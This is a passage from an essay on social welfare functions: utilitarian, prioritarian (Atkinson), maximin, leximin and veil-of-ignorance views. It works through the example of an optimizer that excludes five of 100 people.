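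Even if we accept the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, the utilities in the sum describe people's attitudes to gambles and may not measure their well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark pressed this objection. If utility is, say, the square root of well-being, then adding utilities gives extra weight to the worse off, and the theorem supports a prioritarian sum. To get the utilitarian sum, we must also assume that a gamble is good for someone in proportion to the well-being she can expect from it. An even chance of doubling her well-being or losing all of it would then be exactly as good for her as keeping what she has, which is hard to believe.

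Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" had no precise scale that could differ from utility, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. On her defence, the numbers in the 100-person example would also represent how people should gamble, so a person at 10 would have to accept an even chance of 20 or 0 as a fair trade. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that the theorem is also limited to risk, where the probabilities are given, and does not extend to uncertainty, where they aren't.

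In AI research, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) cite the theorem in *The Sign Estimator* to justify average utility across a population as the target for training language models, though they find that the standard method of training on people's comparisons misses that target.

### Who bears the loss

If the 95 gain 0.53 each instead of 0.52, the total is slightly higher than before. A utilitarian must then call the outcome better, even though five people have lost nearly everything and nobody else has gained much. Sen (1979) objects in *Equality of What?* that utilitarianism lets the smallest gain in the total outweigh the most blatant inequality. John Rawls objects more broadly that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person who endures pain at the dentist gets the benefit herself, but the five get nothing in return for their losses.

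In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) reply that the people who benefit are also separate persons, each with only one life, and that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the needy already accepts uncompensated losses. They add that a utilitarian can regret a harm for the victim's own sake and still think it justified. The tax example doesn't carry over well to the five, because such taxes move money from people with more to people with less, while the optimizer takes from people who were no better off than those it gives to.

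Utilitarians have a stronger reply when resources are being moved. Venkatesh (2025), in *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, imagines giving $500 to Jeff Bezos, who wouldn't notice it, to a professor, who might stay in a nicer hotel, or to a Bangladeshi factory worker, whose annual income it would roughly double. A utilitarian would give it to the factory worker. *Inequality and Social Rank* reports a calculation in which moving a quarter of the income of the richest tenth of a fairly unequal country to the poorest tenth would raise the well-being of the poorest by about 11% and lower that of the richest by about 1%. An optimizer that moved the money back would roughly reverse both changes.

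An experiment supports this. Dwyer and Dunn gave cash from millionaire donors to randomly chosen people in several countries. *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function* recounts that poorer recipients gained more in reported well-being, and that the effects lasted at least six months. But recipients rated their own well-being, and if people near the top of the scale need a bigger improvement to move up a point, the ratings will exaggerate how fast the benefit of extra money diminishes. Hammitt (2026) argues that every method of estimating the value of income to different people relies on strong assumptions, so the weights are ultimately a matter of judgment.

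Sen calls the resulting equality "egalitarianism by serendipity", because it depends on people being alike. In his example, a disabled person gets half as much well-being from any income as someone who is very easy to please. Suppose they share 100 units of income, and the second person's well-being is the square root of her income. The utilitarian sum is highest when the disabled person gets 20 units and the other gets 80. This leaves him with a quarter of her well-being, whereas an equal split would leave him with half. Diminishing returns may therefore not protect a group whose members need more income to reach the same well-being.

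Diminishing returns also do nothing to restrain an optimizer that leaves people out. In the example with incomes of £30,000, the 95 still gain something from each further pound, though less each time, so the optimizer keeps taking. Diminishing returns only make the result worse by a utilitarian's standards. They don't do even that in the original example, because its numbers are already levels of well-being. There, a utilitarian has to accept that 95 gains of 0.53 outweigh the ruin of five people. Many people wouldn't. In a British survey by Oparina (2026), the median respondent rejected a plain sum even when what was being added up was life satisfaction.

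## Prioritarian sums: how the loss grows with the weight on the worse off

Derek Parfit made the best-known case for giving extra weight to the worse off in a 1991 lecture. He used Thomas Nagel's example of a family with two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition. The healthy child would do better in a suburb, and the sick child would get better treatment in a city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives Parfit's numbers. In the city, the healthy child's well-being is 20 and the sick child's is 10. In the suburb, they are 25 and 9. The utilitarian sum favours the suburb by 34 to 30, so anyone who still chooses the city needs a reason to give the sick child's gain of 1 more weight than the healthy child's loss of 5.

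One possible reason to give the worse off more weight is that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit thought this view had an absurd consequence. If an optimizer that had ruined five people out of 100 went on to ruin the other 95, the inequality would disappear, so the view implies that things would have got better in one respect. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. He proposed instead that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and he compared being badly off to being at high altitude. People high on a mountain struggle to breathe, and they would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, the five people at 0.1 have an urgent claim to help because their own lives are going badly, however everyone else is doing.

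### The loss at each value of γ

Economists call the functions that the priority parameter γ generates Atkinson functions, after Anthony Atkinson, or isoelastic functions, because a 1% rise in someone's well-being always lowers the weight on her further gains by about γ%. In symbols, the equally distributed equivalent, e, is the level for which

g(e) = [g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)] / n

Suppose everyone starts at w, and a share s of them fall to a fraction φ of that level while the others stay where they are. Then

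g(e) = (1 − s) g(w) + s g(φw)

Substituting the Atkinson function and dividing by the starting value gives the fraction of the equivalent that remains:

e / w = (1 − s + sφ^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

When γ = 1, the function is a logarithm, and the fraction is φ^s.

In the 100-person example, five people fall from 10 to 0.1, so s is 0.05 and φ is 0.01. The last column of the table shows how much each of the other 95 would have to gain for society to be no worse off.

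| γ | Equivalent afterwards (10 before) | Loss if the 95 gain nothing | Loss if the 95 share what the five lost | Gain each of the 95 needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 5% | 0% | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 9.1 | 9% | 4% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 21% | 17% | 2.74 |
| 1.5 | 4.8 | 52% | 51% | 26.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 83% | 83% | no gain is enough |

Giving the 95 what the five lost makes a real difference when γ is low but almost none at γ = 2, where a small gain to someone at 0.1 counts 10,000 times as much as the same gain to someone at 10. At γ = 2, excluding just one person in 100 halves the equivalent if that person falls from 10 to 0.1.

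At γ = 2, no gain to the counted people can make up for the losses of the excluded, because g(w) is −1/w, which never rises above zero. Someone at 10 contributes −0.1, so even limitless well-being would add only 0.1 to the sum, while someone who falls from 10 to 0.1 lowers it by 9.9. To make up for one such fall, we would need to double the well-being of 198 people, and the example has only 19 counted people for each excluded one. Compensation becomes impossible in this example once γ passes about 1.65, but gains to a larger population could still outweigh the losses of the five excluded people.

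### When the loss becomes total

Now let the floor drop towards zero. If γ is below 1, the excluded people's term in the formula disappears, and what remains is

(1 − s)^(1/(1−γ))

With five people in 100 excluded, the loss can't exceed about 10% at γ = 0.5. The limit rises to 40% at γ = 0.9 and more than 99% at γ = 0.99. When γ is 1 or more, the loss can approach 100%, because the equivalent goes to zero as the excluded people's welfare does, however few they are.

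In practice, a small group's well-being gains influence over the total gradually as γ rises, with no sudden change at the threshold of γ = 1. To halve the equivalent, the well-being of the five would have to fall to about a millionth of its former level at γ = 1, but only to about a twentieth at γ = 2. For γ above 1, the equivalent can never exceed the floor multiplied by s^(−1/(γ−1)), however well off everyone else is. That multiple is 20 at γ = 2 and about 4.5 at γ = 3, and it shrinks towards 1 as γ grows and the rule approaches maximin.

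### Where zero is

All these results depend on ratios of well-being, which depend on where we put zero. If we put it ten units lower, the same lives are at 20 and 10.1, so the five lose about half their well-being instead of 99%. At γ = 2, the equivalent then falls by 0.9 units instead of 8.3. The average falls by about 0.5 either way. A critic could reasonably say that the 83% in the table comes from the scale and has little to do with morality.

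Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, defend the Atkinson functions partly because they are the only prioritarian ones whose rankings don't depend on the unit of well-being. Multiplying everyone's number by three, for example, changes no ranking. But the analyst must still choose which life counts as zero. Adler and Treich call this zero the "point of absolute priority" because the weight on a small gain, w^(−γ), grows without limit as a person approaches it. This happens at every γ above 0, including 0.5, where the total loss in the example stays below 10%. The total is finite at 0.5 because the weight is very large only over a very short stretch near zero.

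They suggest setting zero at or below the worst life that could occur in the cases being compared and, for consumption, at or below subsistence, the least a person can survive on. They accept that others may disagree, since a very low zero can imply strange ratios between ordinary lives. On their suggestion, the five people at 0.1 have close to the worst life in the comparison, so it is less surprising that their fall dominates the total.

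Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, argues that no choice of zero works. If zero is the level at which a life stops being worth living, some lives may fall below it, where the Atkinson functions are either undefined or give perverse results. At γ = 3, for example, making someone below zero worse off counts as an improvement. Zero could instead be the worst possible life, but there may be no such life, since any amount of suffering could be greater.

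We could also set zero separately for each decision, at the worst outcome available. Nebel illustrates the problem with two equally miserable people, Ann and Bob. We can give each of them 1 unit or give Bob 3. With zero at their current level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the sum of square roots is higher if we help both. Now add a third option that leaves each of them 100 units worse off than they are now. Zero moves down by 100, the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the sum is higher if we help only Bob, so adding an option that nobody would want has reversed the choice between the other two.

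No prioritarian formula can cover both positive and negative well-being while keeping the unit irrelevant. Suppose one person's rise from 0 to 1 exactly makes up for another's fall from 0 to −v. If the unit is irrelevant, a rise to 2 must exactly make up for a fall to −2v. But on a concave curve, the second half of the rise counts for less than the first, and the second half of the fall counts for more, so the doubled fall outweighs the doubled rise. Nebel avoids this problem by treating well-being as a quantity with a unit, like a length in metres. A function can then refer to particular levels of well-being, because when we change the unit, we convert the function along with the numbers.

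That would allow functions that pass smoothly through zero, such as log(well-being + 10), which works for any life above −10 and puts the loss in the example at about 7% instead of 21%. Every strictly concave function puts the loss above the utilitarian 5%, so the claim that a small group's collapse causes a loss larger than the group's share doesn't depend on the scale. But the claim that the loss can be total depends on where zero is set, so it needs a defence of that choice as well as of priority for the worse off.

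### How much priority to give

Parfit's numbers give a rough idea of how large γ must be to favor the city. The suburb scores higher with both the square root and the logarithm, and the city comes out ahead only when γ is above about 1.9. At that value, excluding five people in 100 lowers the equivalent by nearly 80%. Someone who is confident that the city is the right choice for the children may find this hard to accept, because it implies that a society with 95 people at 10 and five near the floor is only about as good as one where everyone is at 2. Parfit's numbers were illustrative, but the conflict would arise with any function that gives strong priority at every level of well-being.

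We can't settle the value of γ by observing how people and governments behave. Adler and Treich point out that both usually trade off morality against self-interest, so their choices don't reveal what an impartial observer would do. A γ inferred from a country's tax rates, for example, would reflect the influence of its voters and lobbyists as well as its concern for the poor.

Surveys can ask people for impartial judgments, but many figures that look like estimates of γ are about money. Those from the British Treasury and the happiness surveys, for instance, are values of η, which concerns income. Estimating γ requires asking about equal gains in well-being. Oparina's survey came closer by asking about life satisfaction, and the median respondent's refusal to simply add it up across people suggests a γ above zero.

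The two kinds of curvature combine in a simple way when η is below 1. If c units of resources give a person well-being proportional to c^(1−η), then applying an Atkinson function to that well-being gives a power of c equal to (1 − η)(1 − γ). This is the same as applying a single Atkinson function to resources with a curvature of

η + γ − ηγ

With η and γ both at 0.5, the combined curvature is 0.75. With η at 0.5 and γ at 2, it is 1.5, which is less than γ alone because diminishing returns have already reduced a hundredfold difference in resources to a tenfold difference in well-being. The combined curvature would also be 1.5 if η were 0 and γ were 1.5, so we can't infer how much priority someone gives to the worse off from her judgments about resources alone.

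The formula doesn't apply at η = 1, the Treasury's value, because well-being is then the logarithm of income, which has no lowest value, so zero income can't serve as the zero of well-being. Using it anyway gives 1 whatever γ is, wrongly suggesting that priority makes no difference. Adler and Treich instead set the zero of well-being at a positive income. Take two people with £3,000 and £30,000 a year. For a utilitarian, an extra pound is worth ten times as much to the poorer one. For a prioritarian with γ = 1, it counts 31 times as much if the zero is set at £1,000, and 67 times as much if it is set at £2,000.

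### How averages hide a collapse

Designers often know only each group's average welfare, so they may apply a concave function to those averages. Suppose the 100 people live in five neighbourhoods of 20, and the optimizer excludes one person in each. Every neighbourhood's average falls from 10 to 9.505. Because no neighbourhood is worse off than another, the function gives none of them priority. The equivalent is therefore also 9.505, and the loss is 5% at every value of γ.

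If all five excluded people live in the same neighbourhood, its average falls to about 7.5, and the loss at γ = 2 is only 6%. The loss reaches the full 83% only if the designer puts the five in a group of their own, which requires knowing in advance whom the optimizer will harm.

Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, makes a similar point about opportunity. Different racial groups can have the same distribution of opportunities while individuals within each group have very unequal ones. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose that AI systems maximize a social welfare function over individuals, so that designers don't have to decide which groups to protect. In their example of a bank deciding on mortgages, they list the applicants, the bank, its stockholders and the wider community as possible stakeholders, but consider only the applicants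 for simplicity. Using individuals avoids the problem with averages, but a person left out of the function still has no effect on the result.

Climate economists have measured how much averaging incomes can matter. They use models of the climate and the economy to find an optimal carbon price, the price on emissions that best balances the cost of cutting them against the damage they cause. One of these models, William Nordhaus's RICE, divides the world into 12 regions and treats everyone in a region as having its average income. In *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (2015), Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues built a version called NICE that includes inequality within regions. They split each region into five income groups using World Bank estimates, according to Pacific Standard's *Climate Change Could Cost More Than We Thought*.

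The new model's results matched those of RICE when damage was proportional to income, but its optimal policy cut emissions considerably more when damage fell mainly on the poor. This could change the carbon price as much as switching between the discount rates favored by Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern, whose dispute over discounting had dominated the field.

The welfare loss from climate damage can depend heavily on who bears it. Suppose a region has two people with incomes of 2 and 18, and we use the logarithm of income, so the equally distributed equivalent is 6. Damage costs the region 1 unit in total, which lowers average income by 5% however the loss is divided. The equivalent also falls by 5% if each person loses 5% of their income, but it falls by 29% if the poorer person bears the whole cost.

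NICE applies the concave function to consumption, so the study shows what averaging can hide but not how large γ should be. In Princeton University's *More aggressive climate policies are needed to save the future poor* (2015), Marc Fleurbaey, one of the researchers, warns against assuming that future generations "will be uniformly rich". Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues (2017), from the same team, later used NICE to compare the importance of inequality within regions with that of time preference, aversion to inequality and the assumed severity of climate damage. More recently, *A multi-model assessment of inequality and climate change* compared estimates from NICE and several other models of how climate policy affects inequality.

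### Priority for groups

Philosophers sometimes want to protect a group. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) imagines future AI systems that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. The resources that support one happy human could support ten such systems, each with 100 times the human's well-being. A utilitarian sum would favour replacing humanity entirely. A sum of the square roots of well-being would too, because replacing one human with ten systems multiplies that human's contribution by 100.

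Hong's remedy is to add up well-being within each group and apply the concave function to the group totals. If x is the percentage of resources that goes to humans and y the percentage that goes to the AI systems, the square root version maximizes

√x + √(1000y), with x + y = 100

The best split gives humanity about 0.1% of the resources. With the logarithm, each group gets half. Extending the calculation to γ = 2 gives humanity about 97%, because the less efficient group needs more resources to reach a given level. Humanity's share therefore depends heavily on γ, which nobody knows how to set.

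It also depends on what counts as a group. The view becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each person is a separate group, and the utilitarian sum if everyone belongs to one group. Hong proposes that the groups that matter are typically those whose defining features help explain large differences in well-being, and accepts that our judgments about fair distribution have to guide the choice of groups.

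Splitting a group can by itself raise the total. Under the square root, a group with 1,000 units contributes about 32, but two groups with 500 each contribute a total of about 45. A society could then appear to improve by slightly oppressing its bald members until they counted as a group. To block this, Hong holds that we can't compare populations that contain different groups. The drawback is that creating a new group through oppression doesn't count as making things worse either.

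Using group totals also favours small groups, whether or not their members are badly off. Suppose the five people in the example form one group and the other 95 form another, all still at 10. With the logarithm, an extra unit for the five counts 19 times as much as one for the 95, because there are fewer of them. Hong describes a worse case, in which a handful of royals live alongside a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. The masses can have the larger total, and the theory may then favour adding one more royal with a mediocre life over doubling everyone else's well-being. Hong considers other ways of adding up well-being within a group, but is also willing to accept this result as a drawback of protecting humanity. If excluded people are spread across the recognized groups, group totals hide the collapse in their well-being, just as averages do.

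### Objections to priority, and the problem of risk

John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is distinct from utilitarianism. If we call g(w) "well-being" instead of w, the prioritarian sum becomes a utilitarian one. Prioritarians reply that we should first measure well-being independently of how we plan to distribute it. The reply is sound if such a measure exists, but the dispute over Harsanyi's theorem suggests that one is difficult to find.

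Sufficientists object that priority should stop once people have enough. Few of us feel much urgency about helping the rich catch up with the super-rich. The Atkinson functions are especially open to this objection because they depend only on ratios. If everyone started at 1,000 and five people fell to 10, the loss at γ = 2 would be 83%, the same as in the original example, even though the five would be as well off as everyone was at the start of that example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply about lifespans. If half the population lived for 300 years and the other half for 100, and a drug could give everyone 200 instead, the equal outcome would seem better even though 100 years may already be enough. That supports some priority for the worse off at high levels of well-being, but it doesn't show that priority should depend only on ratios.

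Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve have a different objection, about choices that affect only one person. Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and must choose a treatment before she knows which. Treating for the severe one would leave her with a well-being of 4 if it occurs and 7 if the slight one does. Treating for the slight one would leave her with 2 or 10 respectively. Her expected well-being is higher with the second treatment, 6 against 5.5, but the expected sum of square roots is higher with the first. It seems wrong to deny Anandi the treatment that is better for her when nobody else is affected.

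Some prioritarians answer that priority is a rule for settling conflicts between people, so it does not apply to Anandi's case. *Prioritarianism*, a 2019 defence of the view, argues that her autonomy matters when the choice affects only her and explains why the two kinds of case differ. Others accept the verdict and say it is morally more urgent to help her in the future where she is worse off.

The problem returns when more people are involved. Abel and Beth, from the earlier case against egalitarians, both prefer tossing a coin for 80 or 20 to having 45 for certain. The sum of square roots is the same either way, so a prioritarian with γ above 0.5 would forbid the toss. To avoid overruling them, she could apply the concave function to each person's expected well-being (ex ante prioritarianism). She would then choose the toss, which gives each person an expected 50 rather than 45, but she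 would consider its outcome worse however the coin landed. No prioritarian rule can both respect unanimous preferences about gambles like this and avoid such choices. Prioritarians reply that the same is true of any view that favours Pigou-Dalton transfers.

Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism can give opposite results when people are excluded. Suppose a lottery decides which five of the 100 people an optimizer leaves out, and each of the other 95 gains 0.53. Before the draw, everyone's expected well-being is slightly above 10, so ex ante prioritarianism counts the lottery as a gain. Ex post prioritarianism, which evaluates the outcome, counts it as a loss to society of about 17% at γ = 1. Real exclusion is rarely a fair lottery. The residents of Leonia, for example, lived beside the bridge before anyone wrote the app. If everyone knows in advance who will lose, both versions count the loss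 in full.

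## Maximin and leximin: when one excluded person sets the total

Under a prioritarian sum, the number of people an optimizer ruins matters, but less as γ rises. The table gives the equally distributed equivalent of the 100-person society after one, five or fifty people fall from 10 to 0.1 while everyone else stays at 10.

| γ | One person falls | Five people fall | Fifty people fall |
|---|---|---|---|
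| 0 | 9.90 | 9.51 | 5.05 |
| 2 | 5.03 | 1.68 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Infinity (maximin) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Ruining fifty people reduces welfare fifty times as much as ruining one when γ = 0, but at γ = 10 the two outcomes differ by only 0.06 on a scale where everyone started at 10.

The columns converge because of the ceiling given earlier. For γ above 1, even unlimited well-being for everyone else can't raise the equivalent above the floor multiplied by s^(−1/(γ−1)), where s is the share of people at the floor. If one person in 100 is at the floor, the multiple is 100 at γ = 2, about 1.7 at γ = 10 and about 1.05 at γ = 100. Since the equivalent also can't be below the floor, it approaches the floor as γ grows. *Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics for humans and AI systems, calls this limiting case "Rawlsianism".

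Under maximin, excluding one person and leaving them at 0.1 therefore lowers welfare by as much as doing the same to five people or half the population. If a regulator based its fines on maximin, a company that had already ruined one person could ruin 49 more without paying a larger fine.

### When somebody is already worse off

Now suppose Dan, one of the 95 people the optimizer counts, has an incurable illness that keeps him at 0.05. The other 99 people start at 10. The optimizer pushes the five it excludes down to 0.1, as before. Maximin welfare stays at 0.05, so the loss is zero. It would also be zero if the optimizer pushed all 99 down to Dan's level.

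High values of γ have nearly the same effect. With Dan in the society and no gains to anyone, the fall of the five lowers the equivalent by 21% at γ = 1 and by 62% at γ = 2. The loss then shrinks to 33% at γ = 3, 7% at γ = 5 and 0.1% at γ = 10. Past a certain point, giving more priority to the worst off reduces the protection for people who are almost as badly off. This matters in practice because any large population probably includes somebody in Dan's position.

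Leximin does register the loss. Here is everyone's well-being, listed from lowest to highest:

- before: 0.05, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, …
- after: 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 10 + x, …

The first places are equal. In the second place, 10 is greater than 0.1, so the earlier state is better and the comparison stops there. The gain x comes later in the list, so it can't change the result however large it is. Leximin also ranks ruining one person above ruining five, other things being equal, because the lists first differ at the second victim's place, where the value is higher if only one person is ruined.

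Leximin ranks outcomes without measuring the distance between them, so it can show that the optimizer made things worse but not by how much. It also compares the better-off people only when the worst-off are exactly tied. If ruining the five raised Dan from 0.05 to 0.06, both leximin and maximin would rank that outcome higher. An error of 0.01 in estimating Dan's well-being would be enough to reverse the ranking.

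### What Rawls proposed

John Rawls, the philosopher most associated with maximin, didn't intend it for lists like these. His difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", as quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it, so an optimizer that silenced the five would violate Rawls's theory whatever their incomes.

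The difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, explains that Rawls measures how people fare under those institutions by their share of primary goods such as income. Rawls compares social positions, such as that of a typical unskilled worker, so one person's exceptional misfortune doesn't determine the result.

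This largely removes the problem with Dan. His illness doesn't determine the prospects of people in his social class, so a policy that ruined a whole class would still count as a loss. But if the five excluded people came from five different classes, their ruin would hardly change any class's prospects, and the principle would miss it for the same reason neighbourhood averages did.

It is also unclear which optimizers the principle covers. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether the basic structure includes only legally coercive institutions or any institution with profound enough effects. The first view excludes a private company's navigation app, while the second might include a system that decided who could get a loan anywhere in a country.

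### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, first considers maximin as a rule for individual choices. In his example, you can take a dull, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but you must fly to Chicago tomorrow to take the excellent one. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so maximin requires you to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. The same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street.

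Harsanyi then turns to morality. Two patients have pneumonia, and a doctor has enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. The difference principle, as Harsanyi reads it, requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. In another case, society can use spare resources to teach higher mathematics to someone with an exceptional gift for it, or to give someone with a severe intellectual disability training that would help only slightly. Maximin requires providing the training, even if that means denying any number of other people a higher education.

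Rawls thought such priority followed from Kant's demand that we treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi replies that denying someone a resource she has no prior claim to isn't using her as a means. And if it were, denying the healthy patient a cure to give somebody else a small benefit would be a worse case of it.

In 1974, Rawls answered the counterexamples by calling maximin "a macro not a micro principle" that was never meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi considered this "a singularly inept defense". He argued that a country must also decide whether its health system favours the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a situation would have to involve before different moral principles applied.

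Harsanyi is right that the number of people involved can't mark the boundary. Rawls draws it better, by arguing that the right principle for regulating a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. Weithman relies on this idea, which lets a hospital and a constitution follow different rules whatever their size. But it doesn't fully answer the health example, since how a country distributes medical care is plausibly part of its basic structure.

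Harsanyi accepts maximin as an approximation in fields such as optimal taxation, because it needs less detailed comparisons of people's utility. If a study based on maximin put the top tax rate at 50%, he says, a utilitarian could conclude that the right rate was no higher than that, and probably a little lower.

In each of Harsanyi's counterexamples, the person who is already worst off gains a little while others lose a lot. The case of the excluded people is the opposite, because the optimizer gives many people a little while a few lose nearly everything. One can agree with him about the antibiotic and still think that no number of small gains could justify what happens to the five.

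### The two tyrannies

That combination of views is hard to maintain. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, consider the view that a tiny gain to well-off people, however many there are, cannot justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. They prove that anyone who holds this view must accept maximin if they also accept replication invariance and standard conditions such as the Pigou-Dalton principle. Replication invariance means that if one outcome is at least as good as another, it remains so when everybody in both is copied the same number of times.

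Suppose Ana is at 1 and 99 other people are at 10. If gains of 0.5 to the well-off can never justify a loss of 1 to somebody at the bottom, however many people gain, then it is also acceptable to give somebody at the bottom 1 unit when every well-off person has to lose 0.5.

If we make 1,000 copies of this society, there are 1,000 Anas at 1 and 99,000 people at 10. Our rule allows us to raise one Ana from 1 to 2 while all 99,000 lose 0.5. She can then share her extra unit equally with the other 999 Anas through Pigou-Dalton transfers, which don't make the outcome worse. Every Ana is now at 1.001 and everybody else is at 9.5. By replication invariance, the same trade is acceptable in the original society, where Ana gains a thousandth of a unit and 99 people lose half a unit each. Repeating it ten times gives Ana a hundredth of a unit and takes 5 units from each of the others. With more copies,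 her gain would be even smaller.

So a rule meant to protect Ana from being outweighed by small gains to many people ends up sacrificing everyone else for almost nothing, which was Harsanyi's objection. Prioritarian sums avoid that, but they allow enough small gains to outweigh a disaster. At γ = 2, gains of 0.53 each to about 9,800 people at 10 would make up for the ruin of the five, and 9,800 is a small number of people for a system with a billion users.

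In a questionnaire reported in *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics* (Fleurbaey, Cowell and Tungodden), a majority of participants rejected both tyrannies. The published version, *The tyranny puzzle in social preferences* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2015), adds a proof that the dilemma is more severe than earlier work had recognized. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, participants chose between harming one person and spreading a larger total of harm, measured in seconds, over a group. They spared the individual in 59% of trials and on average assigned the group 68 more seconds of harm to do so. These choices fall well short of the absolute priority that maximin requires, but a utilitarian would never have accepted the extra harm.

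A compromise between the two may be possible. Sakamoto's *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* shows that one version of the demand that many gains should count is incompatible with even minimal protection for the worst off, while another version is compatible with it. We could also give up replication invariance, but then the right treatment of Ana might change merely because an identical society existed alongside hers.

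### Not knowing whether you will be excluded

Rawls defends his principles with a thought experiment like Harsanyi's, in which people choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Suppose you must approve or reject the optimizer before learning whether you are one of the five. You stay at 10 if you reject it, and end up at either 0.1 or 10 + x if you approve it.

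Harsanyi would have you assume an equal chance of being each person and maximize your expected utility. You have a 5% chance of being excluded, so you approve the optimizer if x is above 0.52, the utilitarian threshold. Rawls denies that you can assign these probabilities behind the veil. He has you judge each option by its worst position, so you would reject the optimizer at any x.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, takes a position between them. She keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but lets people give extra weight to the worse possibilities. You count in full whatever you are sure to get, here 0.1. You then add the possible improvement on it, 9.9 + x, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability p. Someone who maximizes expected utility uses p itself as the weight. Buchak's example of a cautious person uses p², which gives 0.95², or about 0.90. You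 would then approve only if

0.1 + 0.9025 × (9.9 + x) > 10

which requires x to be above 1.07. The next table shows how the required gain depends on the number of people excluded.

| Excluded out of 100 | Harsanyi | Buchak, with p² | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | no gain is enough |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.07 | no gain is enough |
| 50 | 9.9 | 29.7 | no gain is enough |

Buchak's rule for societies has the same form, with shares of the population in place of probabilities. In *Relative priority* (Buchak, 2022), she points out that maximin is the extreme case, in which a benefit has no weight unless everybody receives it. In less extreme cases, the number of people affected matters, so the five still count despite Dan. With p² and Dan at 0.05, the five's fall lowers the value of the society by nearly 10%. The rule also avoids the prioritarian's problem of where to put zero, because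 a person's weight depends on her rank, not her level.

Buchak argues that everyone should use the same cautious weights, even though some people enjoy risk. In her example, an acquaintance has a hurt shoulder. Heat will cure a spasm but cause intense pain if he has pulled a muscle, while ice is safe but helps less. You might gamble on heat for yourself, but if you don't know his attitude to risk, you should give him ice. She concludes that when choosing for strangers we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, and that choosing social rules means choosing for strangers. Her argument doesn't determine how cautious that attitude is, so p² is only an illustration.

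In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) objects that when outcomes are uncertain, Buchak's method can recommend choices that go against everyone's preferences, and even choices that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman objects to the assumption of equal chances. To use it, people behind the veil would have to know how many of them each set of principles would put in each social class, and he doubts that anyone could know this about principles for a whole society. Similarly, when an optimizer's designers have overlooked a group, they usually can't say how large it is. In the table, that number strongly affects the gain that Harsanyi and Buchak require, but not Rawls's answer.

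Harsanyi thinks nobody can really avoid using probabilities, because a person who follows maximin behaves as if she were almost certain to be the worst off. It is hard to describe your behaviour in any other way if you would turn down the optimizer for excluding one person in a billion, however large the gain. But Harsanyi also interprets the equal chances morally, as a way of giving everybody's interests the same initial weight. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the whole disagreement is moral. On his account, Harsanyi's set-up expresses an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's expresses autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. If he is right, decision theory can't settle which set-up to use.

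All three arguments protect the five only if the person choosing might turn out to be one of them. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) recasts the veil as a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then picks whom the designer must live as. The designer will care about traffic in Leonia if the opponent can pick someone who lives there, but has no more reason to care than Waze did if the opponent can pick only Waze users.

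### Experiments behind the veil

In an early experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, described in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), 34 groups of five students considered four principles: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximize the average with a cap on inequality. Each group had to agree unanimously on one. Frohlich and his colleagues found support for principles that combine an income floor with maximizing the average, which neither Rawls nor Harsanyi had predicted.

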